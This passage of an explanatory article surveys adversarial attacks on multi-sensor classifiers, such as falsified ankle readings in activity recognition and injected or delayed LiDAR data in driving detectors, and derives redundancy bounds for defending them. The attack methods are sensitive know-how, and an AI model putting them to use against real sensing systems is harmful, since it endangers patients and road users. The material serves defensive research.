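# Sensor redundancy and the robustness of classifiers when features are removed

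## What can an attacker do with only some of a classifier's sensors?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input often comes from sensors. A health-monitoring service may use motion sensors on a patient's body to detect whether the patient is walking or lying down, and a self-driving car combines cameras with radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is on the road ahead. Designers use several sensors because a single one often can't distinguish between some classes. Two sensors may also carry the same information about the class. This overlap is called redundancy, and it determines whether the classifier can still give the right answer after losing a sensor.

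A sensor can drop out because its battery dies or its cable breaks. An attacker who takes control of a sensor can instead leave it on and make it report whatever values serve the attack. Researchers at Osaka University began a line of work on such attacks in 2021.

### Features, groups and errors

A feature is one number that the classifier receives as input, here one channel of one sensor, so a three-axis accelerometer supplies three features. A sensor group is a set of sensors that one attack or one fault could compromise together. The sensors on one device form an obvious group. In *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples* (2024), Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata also identify wider groups: sensors in the same place, sensors of the same kind, and devices that run the same operating system. They cite earlier demonstrations that an attacker can alter a device's readings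 through its software or, with physical access, through its hardware. They also note that each device added for safety may itself have a vulnerability.

Two measures describe how well a classifier recognises a given class. Let TP (true positives) be the number of inputs that it correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) the number that it wrongly assigns to it, and FN (false negatives) the number of members of the class that it assigns elsewhere. Then

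precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose 100 recordings show walking, and the classifier labels 90 recordings "walking", 81 of them correctly. Its precision for walking is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier answer wrongly. The best-known methods for designing one assume that the attacker can read and rewrite every feature, but someone who has broken into only one wristband cannot do this. In a master's thesis at Osaka, *On an adversarial example attack by partially monitoring and tampering input features*, Tsunoda (2021) dropped that assumption by dividing the features of a handwritten-digit classifier into groups and letting the attacker read and rewrite only one group. The Osaka researchers later used the term "sensor-based adversarial example" for an input that the attacker makes the classifier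 get wrong by changing only the values from compromised sensors.

### A missing value and a false one

Feature removal means classifying without the features of chosen sensors, so it requires knowing which sensors to leave out. Nothing marks a false value as false, so the classifier treats it like any other number. A false value can therefore count as evidence for the wrong class, rather than just taking evidence away as a missing value does.

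*CMS-Attack* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of deleting and adding LiDAR points on BEVFusion, a detector that combines LiDAR and cameras to find objects around a car. The attacks altered only the LiDAR data, not the camera images. Deleting half of the LiDAR points in the region of a target car lowered the detector's confidence in that car by 5.4% on average. Adding 140 false points lowered it by 93% when the points were scattered around the target, and by 96% when a search chose their arrangement. The same number of points in the shape of a wall lowered it by only 33%, so the arrangement of false points matters as well as their number. The tests covered 81 target cars and altered recorded data rather than physically interfering with a LiDAR unit. Deleting half of a car's points and adding 140 are also not strictly equivalent changes, and the effect of adding points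 depends on the target. Against buses, which reflect far more laser pulses, the searched arrangement of up to 140 points lowered confidence by about 25%. Still, the choice of how many points to delete or add can't easily explain a gap as wide as that between 5% and 93%.

An attacker can also mislead a classifier by delaying genuine readings. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed one sensor's stream so that its readings reached the detector out of step with the others. Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame cut the standard accuracy score for detecting cars by up to 88.5%.

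Wrong readings also occur without an attack. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (2026) lists sensor faults, natural drift and ordinary changes in the environment among the things a defender must distinguish from malicious manipulation.

### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see, change and know. At each time t, the classifier receives a list x(t) of m feature values. The mask B is a list of the same length, with a 1 for every feature from a compromised sensor and a 0 for every other feature. The attacker sees B ∘ x(t), where ∘ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so every feature from an uncompromised sensor appears as zero.

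The attacker feeds the readings seen so far into a function G, the generator, which returns an amount to add to each feature. The mask applies a second time on the way out, and the classifier receives

x′(t) = x(t) + B ∘ G(B ∘ x(0), …, B ∘ x(t))

Wherever the mask is 0, the added term is also 0, so x′ equals x. The classifier turns the altered sequence into a score for each class, and the attack succeeds when the class the attacker chose beforehand gets the highest score. The equation does not limit the size of the change, whereas in much of the work on images the attacker has to keep the change too small for a person to notice.

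Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, make generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. They assume the attacker has an accurate copy of the classifier, either downloaded, if the service uses an open model, or reconstructed by observing the service's answers. They also assume the attacker has some understanding of how the sensors behave together, such as how a wrist tends to move when an ankle does, which an attacker could gain by buying the same devices and wearing them. The paper represents this understanding with an estimator, a neural network that estimates the values of all the features from the visible ones. The attacker uses the copy and the estimator to prepare the generator in advance, but can't see the current readings of the untouched sensors during the attack.

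### The ankle experiment

Kurniawan and colleagues tested this attacker on MHealth, a public collection of recordings from worn sensors. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *MHEALTH* page, ten volunteers wore devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, each taking 50 readings a second. They performed twelve activities: standing still, sitting, lying down, walking, climbing stairs, bending forward at the waist, raising the arms in front, bending the knees, cycling, jogging, running, and jumping back and forth. They did most of these for a minute each and repeated the others twenty times.

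| Device | Channels | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | acceleration (3), electrocardiogram, the heart's electrical signal (2) | 5 |
| Left ankle | acceleration (3), rate of turn (3), magnetic field (3) | 9 |
| Right wrist | acceleration (3), rate of turn (3), magnetic field (3) | 9 |

An attacker who holds the ankle device therefore has a mask with nine 1s and fourteen 0s.

Kurniawan and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second windows of 500 readings. They trained the classifier, a long short-term memory network (a neural network for sequential data), on eight volunteers' windows and used the other two volunteers, numbers 9 and 10, as the victims. Without an attack, the classifier's precision was at least 94% and its recall at least 93% for each of the twelve activities, although models that received data from only one device confused some of them. The researchers also used integrated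 gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its input features, and found that the classifier drew on more than one device for every activity.

They then gave the attacker control of the ankle device, while the fourteen features from the chest and wrist remained genuine. They measured the share of attacked time slots in which the classifier output the attacker's chosen class. In the most favourable case for the attacker, the generator had learned from the real values of all three devices. Every attempt to pass off arm-raising as knee-bending then succeeded. Passing off jogging as running was much harder, but even for the hardest pair of activities, more than half of the attempts succeeded.

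The attacks succeeded less often as the attacker's knowledge became less accurate, though the drop was uneven. The researchers replaced the real values with guesses from an estimator trained on five other volunteers, and then from one trained on only three. The estimator's mean squared error, averaged within each activity, ranged from about 19 to 29 with five volunteers and from about 25 to 36 with three. With the three-volunteer estimator, arm-raising still passed for walking most of the time, but most attempts to make it pass for jogging or jumping failed.

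The integrated gradients suggest why. In the attack towards walking, the ankle features contributed most to the false classification, and the attacker knew and controlled those exactly. Other attacks moved the input to a region where the untouched chest and wrist readings also counted towards the false class. To reach such a region, the attacker has to know how the classifier will weigh readings that the attacker cannot see, and a poor guess makes the attack miss it. The falsified signals did not have to resemble real recordings of the target activity, because the generator was trained to lower the model's error on the false class, and an unnatural signal can do that.

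These results show that the attack is possible, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would work outside the laboratory. The experiment used one classifier, one data set and an exact copy of the model, and the researchers leave inexact copies and other models to later work. The window counts also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A minute at 50 readings a second yields about 3,000 readings, and the researchers drew 3,072 windows per person from most of the one-minute activities, so neighbouring windows must overlap almost completely and the data effectively come from two victims who performed each activity once.

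### Later attacks on a single sensor

The preprint *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues, 2025) reports a 96.46% success rate on the same data set for attacks that change one sensor at a time. Its abstract ranks accelerometers as the most vulnerable sensors, but its list of contributions points to electrocardiograms, which is a reason to be cautious about the reported rate.

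Research on driving offers firmer evidence, and success again depended on what the attacker knew about the detector. Wang and colleagues used a search to decide where to place false points. Their attack pushed the detector's confidence below 0.3 for all 81 cars when the attacker could read the detector's internal responses, including those to the camera, which is more access than the Osaka attacker has. An attacker who saw only the final detections and had ten tries succeeded for 59% of targets. Placing false points at random in the right region worked for 6%.

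The damage also depends on which sensor the attacker controls. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, degraded either the camera or the radar input of five systems, never both. In one system that estimates distances, the mildest vertical motion blur on the camera image multiplied the average error by about 3.5. Deleting 70% of the radar points raised the same system's error by less than 3%, and distorting the radar's distances by 200% raised it by about 13%. The radar attacks barely affected object detectors. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' design, which relies mainly on the camera and filters or down-weights radar readings before using them. This design limits the harm from false radar readings but leaves the camera as a single point of failure. The radar attacks also followed fixed procedures,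 and an attacker who tailored them to a particular system might do more damage.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on autonomous vehicles in *SoK* and found that combining sensors makes single-sensor attacks harder, since a camera may still see an object that an attacker has erased from the LiDAR data. Only 4 of the 59 surveyed attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combines sensors, so most published success rates come from an easier setting. Many attacks must also deceive the system over consecutive frames before the car brakes or swerves. Yet some surveyed attacks defeat combined sensors by altering data from only one, for example by shaping false LiDAR data so that it dominates the joint result. How much a second sensor hinders an attacker depends on how the classifier uses it.

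In the ankle experiment, the classifier gave wrong answers even though fourteen of its features were unaltered, because it also used the nine false ones. Tsunoda had already concluded in 2021 that the defence is to find the compromised sensors, drop them and classify with the rest. The attacker cannot change features outside the compromised group, so those features may still indicate the true class. One way to find the compromised sensors is to look for answers that change when the classifier leaves a group out. Kurniawan and colleagues note that this defence fails if the attacker controls the sensors needed to tell two classes apart, because the remaining sensors cannot distinguish them.

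## Why does surviving removal require redundant information?

Dropping a compromised device also discards the information its genuine readings would have provided, so the other sensors have to supply that information. This need for redundancy follows from a limit on what any classifier can do with a given set of readings, so it doesn't depend on experimental results.

### The limit on every classifier

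Let Y be the class, X all the readings, X_g the readings from the sensor group g that the operator drops, and X_rest the remaining readings. The argument has four steps.

1. After the removal, the classifier's answer is a function of X_rest alone.
2. The attacker cannot change X_rest, so those readings have the same relation to the class as they had before the attack.
3. That relation fixes a highest achievable accuracy. A classifier reaches it by answering, for each possible reading, with the class that is most probable given that reading. No classifier can exceed it.
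4. The system therefore survives the removal only if X_rest by itself carries enough information to tell the classes apart.

This remaining information is what counts as redundant when a group is removed.

Estimating the missing readings cannot raise the highest accuracy achievable from the remaining ones, because the estimate is itself a function of those remaining readings. It can still help a classifier that expects a full set of features. Roheda, Krim and Riggan (2019), in *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion*, describe a system that detects a damaged sensor and reconstructs its features from a representation shared with the working sensors.

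Statisticians call the lowest possible error rate the Bayes error, and for two classes it has a simple formula. Suppose the classes are equally common, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of the reading x under each. The best classifier chooses the class with the larger probability, and it is wrong whenever the other class produced the reading. Adding up these errors over all possible readings gives

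minimum error = ½ Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = (1 − TV) / 2

where TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)| is the total variation distance between the two classes' readings. It is 0 when both classes produce every reading equally often, and 1 when no reading can come from both.

Suppose a sensor reads "high" 90% of the time for one class and 10% of the time for the other, and "low" otherwise. The total variation distance (TV) between the two classes' readings is then ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, and the minimum error is 10%. If the two classes' readings have the same distribution, TV is 0 and the best classifier does no better than a coin toss. Keeping the error to at most 5% after a removal requires a TV of at least 0.9 between the classes' remaining readings.

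When one class is more common, *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the corresponding formula, which weights p and q by the classes' frequencies. The minimum error can be low even when the sensors are useless. If 95% of recordings show walking and 5% show stair-climbing, a classifier that always outputs "walking" is 95% accurate even with every sensor unplugged. For more than two classes, Pinelis (2017), in *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability*, derived upper and lower limits on the minimum error from the same kind of distance.

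### What a removal costs

Information theory gives a way to separate what the remaining sensors provide from what the removed ones added. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average number of bits by which the readings reduce uncertainty about the class. Two equally likely classes amount to one bit of uncertainty, so sensors that always identify the class provide one bit. The chain rule splits the total:

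I(Y;X) = I(Y;X_rest) + I(Y;X_g | X_rest)

The first term on the right is the information that remains after group g is removed. The last term is the information that g adds to the other readings, which is lost when g is removed. If this loss is zero, the class probabilities given X_rest are the same as those given all the readings, so the best achievable accuracy doesn't change. The loss can be zero even when g is very informative on its own, and large when g is useless on its own.

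Four small cases illustrate this. Each has two equally likely classes, and the figures are for the best possible classifier before and after it loses one sensor.

| Case | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect copies | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Class is the XOR of two sensors | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Three independent 90% sensors | 97.2% | 90% | 0.862 | 0.742 |
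| Three copies of one 90% sensor | 90% | 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 |

In the first case, each sensor always shows the class, so either can replace the other. The second sensor adds no information while both work, so a designer who selects sensors for accuracy alone would leave it out.

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two switches that control the same staircase lamp work this way if the lamp is on when they are in different positions. Someone who can see both switches knows whether the lamp is on, but someone who can see only one can only guess. If a classifier has one sensor on each switch, removing either sensor therefore takes its accuracy from perfect to chance, and better training cannot prevent this. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes a training objective that rewards the information each type of input carries on its own, so that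 losing one input does less harm. It notes that the objective cannot help with XOR, where neither input carries any information on its own.

The three sensors in the third case make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, because all three sensors are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time. After one removal, the two remaining sensors are both right 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. Guessing when they disagree is right half the time, which brings the total accuracy to 90%. Removing a second sensor leaves accuracy at 90% but loses 0.211 bits, more than the 0.120 bits lost in the first removal. It also removes the disagreements that showed when an answer was doubtful. Losing information therefore need not lower accuracy, and the two need not change in proportion.

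In the last case, the three sensors make the same mistakes, so they always vote unanimously and the extra copies never correct an error. Removing one sensor doesn't reduce this system's accuracy, but it reduces the accuracy of the independent sensors by 7.2 percentage points. The independent sensors were more accurate before the removal and are exactly as accurate as the copies after it, so a small drop in accuracy is not an advantage in itself if the initial accuracy was low.

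Correlation between sensors is a poor guide to whether they are redundant. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) constructed several pairs of features whose individual distributions are identical. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, so either feature alone allows about 84% accuracy. In one pair, the features deviate from their class averages almost perfectly in step, so using both is hardly better than using one, and removing one barely lowers accuracy. In another, they deviate in opposite directions, so adding them cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly, and removing one lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The features are strongly correlated within each class in both pairs. When the deviations are independent, the pair allows about 92% accuracy,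 and removing one feature lowers it by about 8 points.

A designer can't use either a classifier's accuracy or the correlation between its sensor readings to infer how well it will tolerate the removal of some readings. That depends on how well the remaining readings separate the classes.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a finer accounting called partial information decomposition. For two sensors, it divides the information about the class into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either sensor. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is available from only one of them. Synergistic information (S) is available only from the two together. The perfect copies have one bit of redundant information, and the XOR sensors have one bit of synergistic information. The parts must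 satisfy three equations:

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(Y;X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y;X₂) = R + U₂

Subtracting the third equation from the first shows that removing sensor 1 loses U₁ + S of information. By the same reasoning, removing sensor 2 loses U₂ + S. If the parts cannot be negative, a system that loses no information whichever sensor is removed must have U₁ = U₂ = S = 0, so all of its information is redundant. A system that can tolerate some loss needs only enough R + U₂ to work without sensor 1, and enough R + U₁ to work without sensor 2.

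The three equations contain four unknowns, so they determine the difference R − S but not the individual parts. Finding the parts requires an additional definition. Williams and Beer defined R by taking, for each class, the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sensors provide about it, and averaging these over the classes.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, recount the best-known objection to Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy. Suppose two sensors each report a separate coin toss, and the class is the pair of results, which makes four classes. The sensors have nothing in common, yet the definition counts one bit as redundant, because each sensor provides one bit about every class and the definition compares only the amount of information, not its content.

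In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) say that a sensor has no unique information if the other sensor would serve at least as well in every possible decision problem. Two sensors that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are interchangeable in this sense, so neither has any unique information. Of the 0.742 bits they provide together, 0.531 are redundant and 0.211 are synergistic. The synergy comes from comparing the readings, because the sensors are right 98.8% of the time when they agree, and the two classes are equally likely when they disagree. This definition makes clear what it means to have no unique information, but *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) points out that it doesn't explain what the size of a nonzero amount means.

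Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. Part of the difficulty is that no decomposition can keep three familiar properties of information at once: amounts are never negative, they obey a chain rule, and they stay the same when someone relabels the outcomes. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows a further problem with more sensors by constructing two three-source systems that have identical parts but different totals.

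The argument about removal does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. In the coin example, Williams and Beer's definition gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, while a definition that sets the redundancy to zero gives each sensor one unique bit. Removing a sensor loses one bit under both definitions, because the sum U₁ + S is always the last term of the chain rule. A designer can measure that term without choosing a definition of redundancy.

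### Redundancy differs from one pair of classes to another

The coin example also shows a practical problem with using a single figure for redundancy. When the second sensor drops out, the first can still distinguish "heads, heads" from "tails, tails", but not from "heads, tails". Four of the six pairs of classes remain distinguishable. Redundancy therefore depends on which two classes the classifier has to separate, as well as on which sensors it loses. For this reason, criticality, the measure that Kurniawan and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a separate value for each pair. The number of sensor groups that must respond differently to the two classes depends on how many groups an attacker can control.

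Average accuracy can easily stay high even when one pair of activities has no redundancy. Twelve activities make 66 pairs. Suppose a removal makes one pair completely indistinguishable and leaves the other 65 fully distinguishable. If the activities are equally common, the ten outside that pair still score 100% and the two in it score 50%, so overall accuracy is about 92%.

The single-device models that Kurniawan and colleagues trained on the activity-recognition data in 2022 show how much a system can still recognise without the other two devices. The table compares each model's recall on the two held-out volunteers with that of the three-device classifier.

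| Activity | Chest only | Wrist only | Ankle only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 48% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Sitting | 54% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Lying down | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Walking | 98% | 53% | 99% | 100% |
| Climbing stairs | 100% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Bending at the waist | 94% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Raising the arms | 75% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Bending the knees | 66% | 80% | 97% | 96% |
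| Cycling | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Jogging | 94% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Running | 89% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Jumping | 94% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Average | 84.2% | 92.1% | 96.5% | 98.6% |

The chest model recognises lying down, walking and stair-climbing almost perfectly, but its recall is only 48% for standing and 54% for sitting. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the chest device cannot distinguish these two postures, which is plausible because the torso is upright and fairly still in both. If the wrist and ankle devices ran the same vulnerable software and an attacker compromised both, only the chest device would be left. On this evidence, the system could then do little better than guess whether the wearer was standing or sitting.

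The wrist model's recall averages 92.1% but is only 53% for walking. Its precision for stair-climbing is only 79%, which suggests that it mistook some of the walking for climbing. But even if every false "climbing stairs" label came from walking, those labels would account for little more than half of the walking windows the model missed, so it must also have confused walking with at least one other activity. The ankle model's lowest recall is 88%, for standing.

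High scores in this table are stronger evidence than low scores about what information the readings contain. If a model separates two activities well, the readings must contain enough information to do so, at least for these two volunteers. A model may fail because that information is missing or because it hasn't learned to use it. A trained model's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what is achievable, and only the distance between the classes' readings gives the upper bound.

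Later results from the same group suggest that a classifier can indeed fail where the information exists. Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, ran a single classifier with one device's features removed at a time. Whichever device they removed, precision averaged about 97% over the twelve activities. But it fell to 71% for stair-climbing without the ankle device, 76% for sitting without the wrist device, and 75% for knee-bending without the chest device. In each case, one of the two remaining devices had been enough for a model of its own in 2022:

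| Activity | Device removed in 2023 | Precision in 2023 | Remaining device | That device alone in 2022 (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | Ankle | 71% | Chest | 98% / 100% |
| Sitting | Wrist | 76% | Ankle | 98% / 97% |
| Bending the knees | Chest | 75% | Ankle | 99% / 97% |

Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain the low precision. The 2023 classifier's design and training are a more likely cause. It can predict several activities at once, and its training penalised leaving out the true activity much more heavily than adding a false one.

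## How much redundancy is enough?

Better training can only use redundancy that the sensors already provide. How much they must provide depends on how many sensor groups an attacker may control and whether the operator knows which ones. If the readings contain no noise, the required redundancy can be found by counting.

### Three conditions for noiseless readings

Suppose a system has n sensor groups, and a reading consists of the values from all of them. A genuine reading of a class is one that a member of the class can produce when nobody interferes. Let d be the smallest number of groups on which two genuine readings from different classes can differ. A group counts once however many features it supplies, so the ankle device in the activity-recognition experiment adds at most one to the count despite its nine features.

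Let d be the smallest number of groups on which genuine readings from different classes differ, and let k be the largest number of groups the attacker may control. If d ≥ k + 1, an operator who knows which k groups to remove can always identify the class from the rest, because genuine readings from different classes still differ on at least one remaining group. If d ≤ k, two classes have genuine readings that differ on at most k groups. Removing those groups leaves identical readings, which no classifier can separate.

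Detecting an attack on up to k unknown groups also requires d ≥ k + 1. The operator raises an alarm whenever the received reading is not a genuine reading of any class. If d ≥ k + 1, changing up to k groups cannot turn a genuine reading of one class into a genuine reading of another, so the system either raises an alarm or gives the right answer. A change that produces another genuine reading of the same class may go unnoticed, but the answer is still right. If d ≤ k, the attacker can turn a genuine reading of one class into a genuine reading of another without raising an alarm.

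Identifying the class when up to k unknown groups are false requires d ≥ 2k + 1, where d is the smallest number of groups on which genuine readings from two different classes differ. The classifier picks the class that has a genuine reading differing from the received one on at most k groups. The true class always has such a reading. If another class had one too, the two genuine readings would differ on at most 2k groups, which is impossible when d ≥ 2k + 1.

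If d ≤ 2k, there are two genuine readings from different classes that differ on at most 2k groups. These groups can be divided into two sets of at most k each. Consider a new reading that matches the first reading on one set, the second reading on the other, and both readings everywhere else. An attacker could produce it from either original by changing at most k groups. The classifier assigns it the same class in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

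A system with d ≥ 2k + 1 can also survive the removal of any 2k known groups. To tolerate k false groups without knowing which ones are false, a system must therefore be able to lose twice that many.

| Smallest difference d | Known groups it can lose | False groups it can notice | False groups it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
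| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

### Erasures and errors

Coding theory, the study of how to send messages over unreliable channels, uses the same arithmetic. A code represents each message by a string of symbols, or codeword, and its minimum distance is the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. An erasure is a symbol missing from a known position, like the reading from a removed sensor, while an error is a wrong symbol in an unknown position, like the reading from a compromised sensor that nobody has identified. A code with minimum distance d can fill in up to d − 1 erasures or detect up to that many errors, but it can correct only half as many errors, rounded down.

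The two kinds of damage can also occur together. Removing e known groups lowers d by at most e, so d must be at least 2k + e + 1 to identify the class when e groups are missing and k others are false. For example, a system that must handle one flat battery and one compromised device at the same time needs d ≥ 4.

Unlike a code's designer, who can choose codewords that lie far apart, a sensor system's designer can choose only the sensors and has to accept the readings that people's movements produce. But a decoder has to recover the exact codeword, while a classifier needs only the class, so two readings of the same activity may differ on a single group without causing errors.

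### Two copies and three

The simplest way to increase d is to copy a sensor. Dual modular redundancy means running two identical units and comparing their outputs. If each sensor always identifies the class correctly, then d = 2, and the system can lose either one. When the sensors disagree, the operator knows that one is wrong but not which.

Triple modular redundancy adds a third unit and takes a majority vote, so d = 3 and two genuine sensors outvote a false one. An attacker who controls two sensors can make them agree on the wrong class and win the vote. The operator could detect that attack by treating every disagreement as an alarm, but then a single false sensor could prevent an answer. A system that corrects up to k false groups and still detects up to s of them, where s is at least k, needs d ≥ k + s + 1. Four copies can therefore correct one false sensor and detect two.

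Copies help only if they belong to different groups. Three accelerometers on one wristband give d = 1 if a single attack can compromise the wristband.

### Three devices, one of them compromised

Worn-sensor systems like the one in the ankle experiment have three devices. If one device gives a false reading and it isn't known which, recovering the class with certainty requires d ≥ 3, so genuine readings from different classes must differ on all three devices. Each device must therefore be able to separate every pair of classes on its own.

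The chest device in that experiment probably fails this test, since a model that used it alone could barely distinguish standing from sitting. Suppose, to simplify, that each device gives one of a few values:

| | Chest | Wrist | Ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | upright | arm hanging | shin vertical |
| Sitting | upright | arm resting | shin sloping |
| Received reading | upright | arm hanging | shin sloping |

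A wrist device may indicate standing while an ankle device indicates sitting and a chest device gives a value that fits both. The wearer could be standing while an attacker falsifies the ankle device, or sitting while an attacker falsifies the wrist device. Each explanation involves one compromised device, so no classifier can do better than guess unless it has some reason to think one explanation more likely. An attacker can create this conflict without seeing the other devices' readings, by replaying an ankle recording of someone sitting while the wearer stands.

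Here d = 2, so the operator can see that something is wrong. If the operator learned that the ankle device was giving the false reading, they could remove it and conclude from the wrist device that the wearer was standing. The classifier could also rule out lying down if all three devices gave different values for it.

More devices make the requirement easier to meet. With five devices and one compromised, d still has to be at least 3, so up to two of the five can fail to separate a given pair of classes. These can be different devices for different pairs, so a system can recover the class even if no single device recognises every activity.

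### The same factor of two in control theory

Control engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, from sensor readings that an attacker may have falsified. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calls a system k-redundant observable if its state can still be worked out after any k sensors are removed. Detecting an attack on up to q sensors requires q-redundant observability, and estimating the state correctly despite the attack (resilient state estimation) requires 2q-redundant observability.

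Their method shows where the factor of two comes from. It builds a separate estimator for each sensor, so a false signal cannot affect the other estimates. It then tests whether a single state could explain all the values in a set of n − q sensors. At least one such set contains no false sensors and passes. A set that contains false sensors might also pass, but at least n − 2q of its sensors are genuine. If every group of n − 2q sensors is enough to determine the state, the state that explains the whole set must be the true one. If some group is not enough, the attacker can supply values that belong to a different state, and the set passes with the wrong answer.

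Kim and colleagues simulated a system with three state variables and four sensors, any two of which determined the state. They falsified the third sensor for two seconds and later the second sensor for three seconds. In the first attack, the algorithm switched to the three genuine sensors and made large errors only during the brief search. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result. With the loose constants they used, the guaranteed limit on the error is more than 2.5, although every state variable stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

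The constants matter because two sensors' values can differ by less than the noise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity Reduction for Resilient State Estimation of Uniformly Observable Nonlinear Systems*, account for this with a number M, which limits how much the full set of sensor values can change relative to the change in the values that remain after a removal. If noise shifts each genuine value by at most δ, the values that pass their test are within (2M + 1)δ of the true ones. When M is large, the remaining sensors barely respond to a difference that the full set shows clearly, so a formally redundant system has little redundancy in practice.

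The 2023 paper also defines redundancy without requiring that the sensors reveal the whole state. It calls a map from states to sensor values k-redundant if any n − k of the n sensor values determine the rest. Without noise, this holds exactly when changing k or fewer values can never turn one genuine list of values into another. If the map is 2q-redundant, the operator can restore all the values after an attack on q unknown sensors. This allows the operator to check small sets of sensors separately, which saves computation. With 30 sensors and three compromised, the operator would have to test 4,060 sets of 27. If the sensors divide into three suitable sets of ten, this falls to 360 smaller tests.

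A classifier needs less redundancy than these results require. Under a k-redundant map, any two distinct readings differ on at least k + 1 sensors, even if they belong to the same class, such as readings of one person walking slowly and walking fast. The counting conditions above apply only to readings from different classes.

### What noise changes

If the noise follows a bell curve, either class can produce any reading, though one may do so extremely rarely. Strictly speaking, d is then 0 and all three conditions fail. The question becomes how low the error rate can be.

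Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, answered it for two equally common classes. Pair the readings of one class with those of the other, in proportion to their probabilities. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can turn both members into the same reading, and 1 otherwise. Let T be the lowest average cost that any way of pairing achieves. Then

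minimum error under attack = (1 − T) / 2

An attacker who may change any k groups can make two readings identical exactly when they differ on at most 2k groups. For digital sensors, which have finitely many possible values, a pair therefore has cost 1 when it differs on at least 2k + 1 groups. If every pair does, T is 1 and the minimum error is 0, which is the same condition as in the noiseless case. Without an attacker, T is the total variation distance, and the formula becomes the earlier (1 − TV) / 2. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of the same kind of formula, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies such limits for more than two classes.

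The three independent 90% sensors from the previous section show how much the attacker's freedom matters. The figures for sensors under attack are based on a majority vote.

| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three sensors genuine | 97.2% |
| One sensor removed, position known | 90% |
| Attacker holds one fixed sensor, position unknown | 81% |
| Attacker picks one sensor after seeing all the readings | 72.9% |

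In a majority vote of three sensors, an attacker who controls one fixed sensor can always make it wrong, so the vote is right only when the other two sensors are right. An attacker who can choose the sensor after seeing the readings can corrupt a second sensor whenever one is already wrong, so the vote is right only when all three sensors start out right.

The formula confirms that no classifier can exceed 72.9% accuracy in the last case. Call the classes A and B. All three sensors are correct in 72.9% of each class's readings, and at least one is wrong in the other 27.1%. However A's readings are paired with B's, at least 72.9% − 27.1% = 45.8% of the pairs must therefore disagree on all three sensors. Some pairing achieves this minimum, so T = 0.458 and the minimum error is 27.1%.

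Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated their limit for image data sets, using attacks that alter every pixel slightly instead of a few groups completely. The gap between the limit and the error of the best robustly trained networks widened as the attacks grew stronger.

### Repeated measurements

Taking more measurements reduces noise, but it cannot help once an attacker controls half of the sensors. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, Ren, Yan and Mo (2017) studied n equally informative sensors that repeatedly measure the same binary condition. An attacker controls a fixed set of k sensors and can coordinate their false values. The operator knows k but not which sensors the attacker controls.

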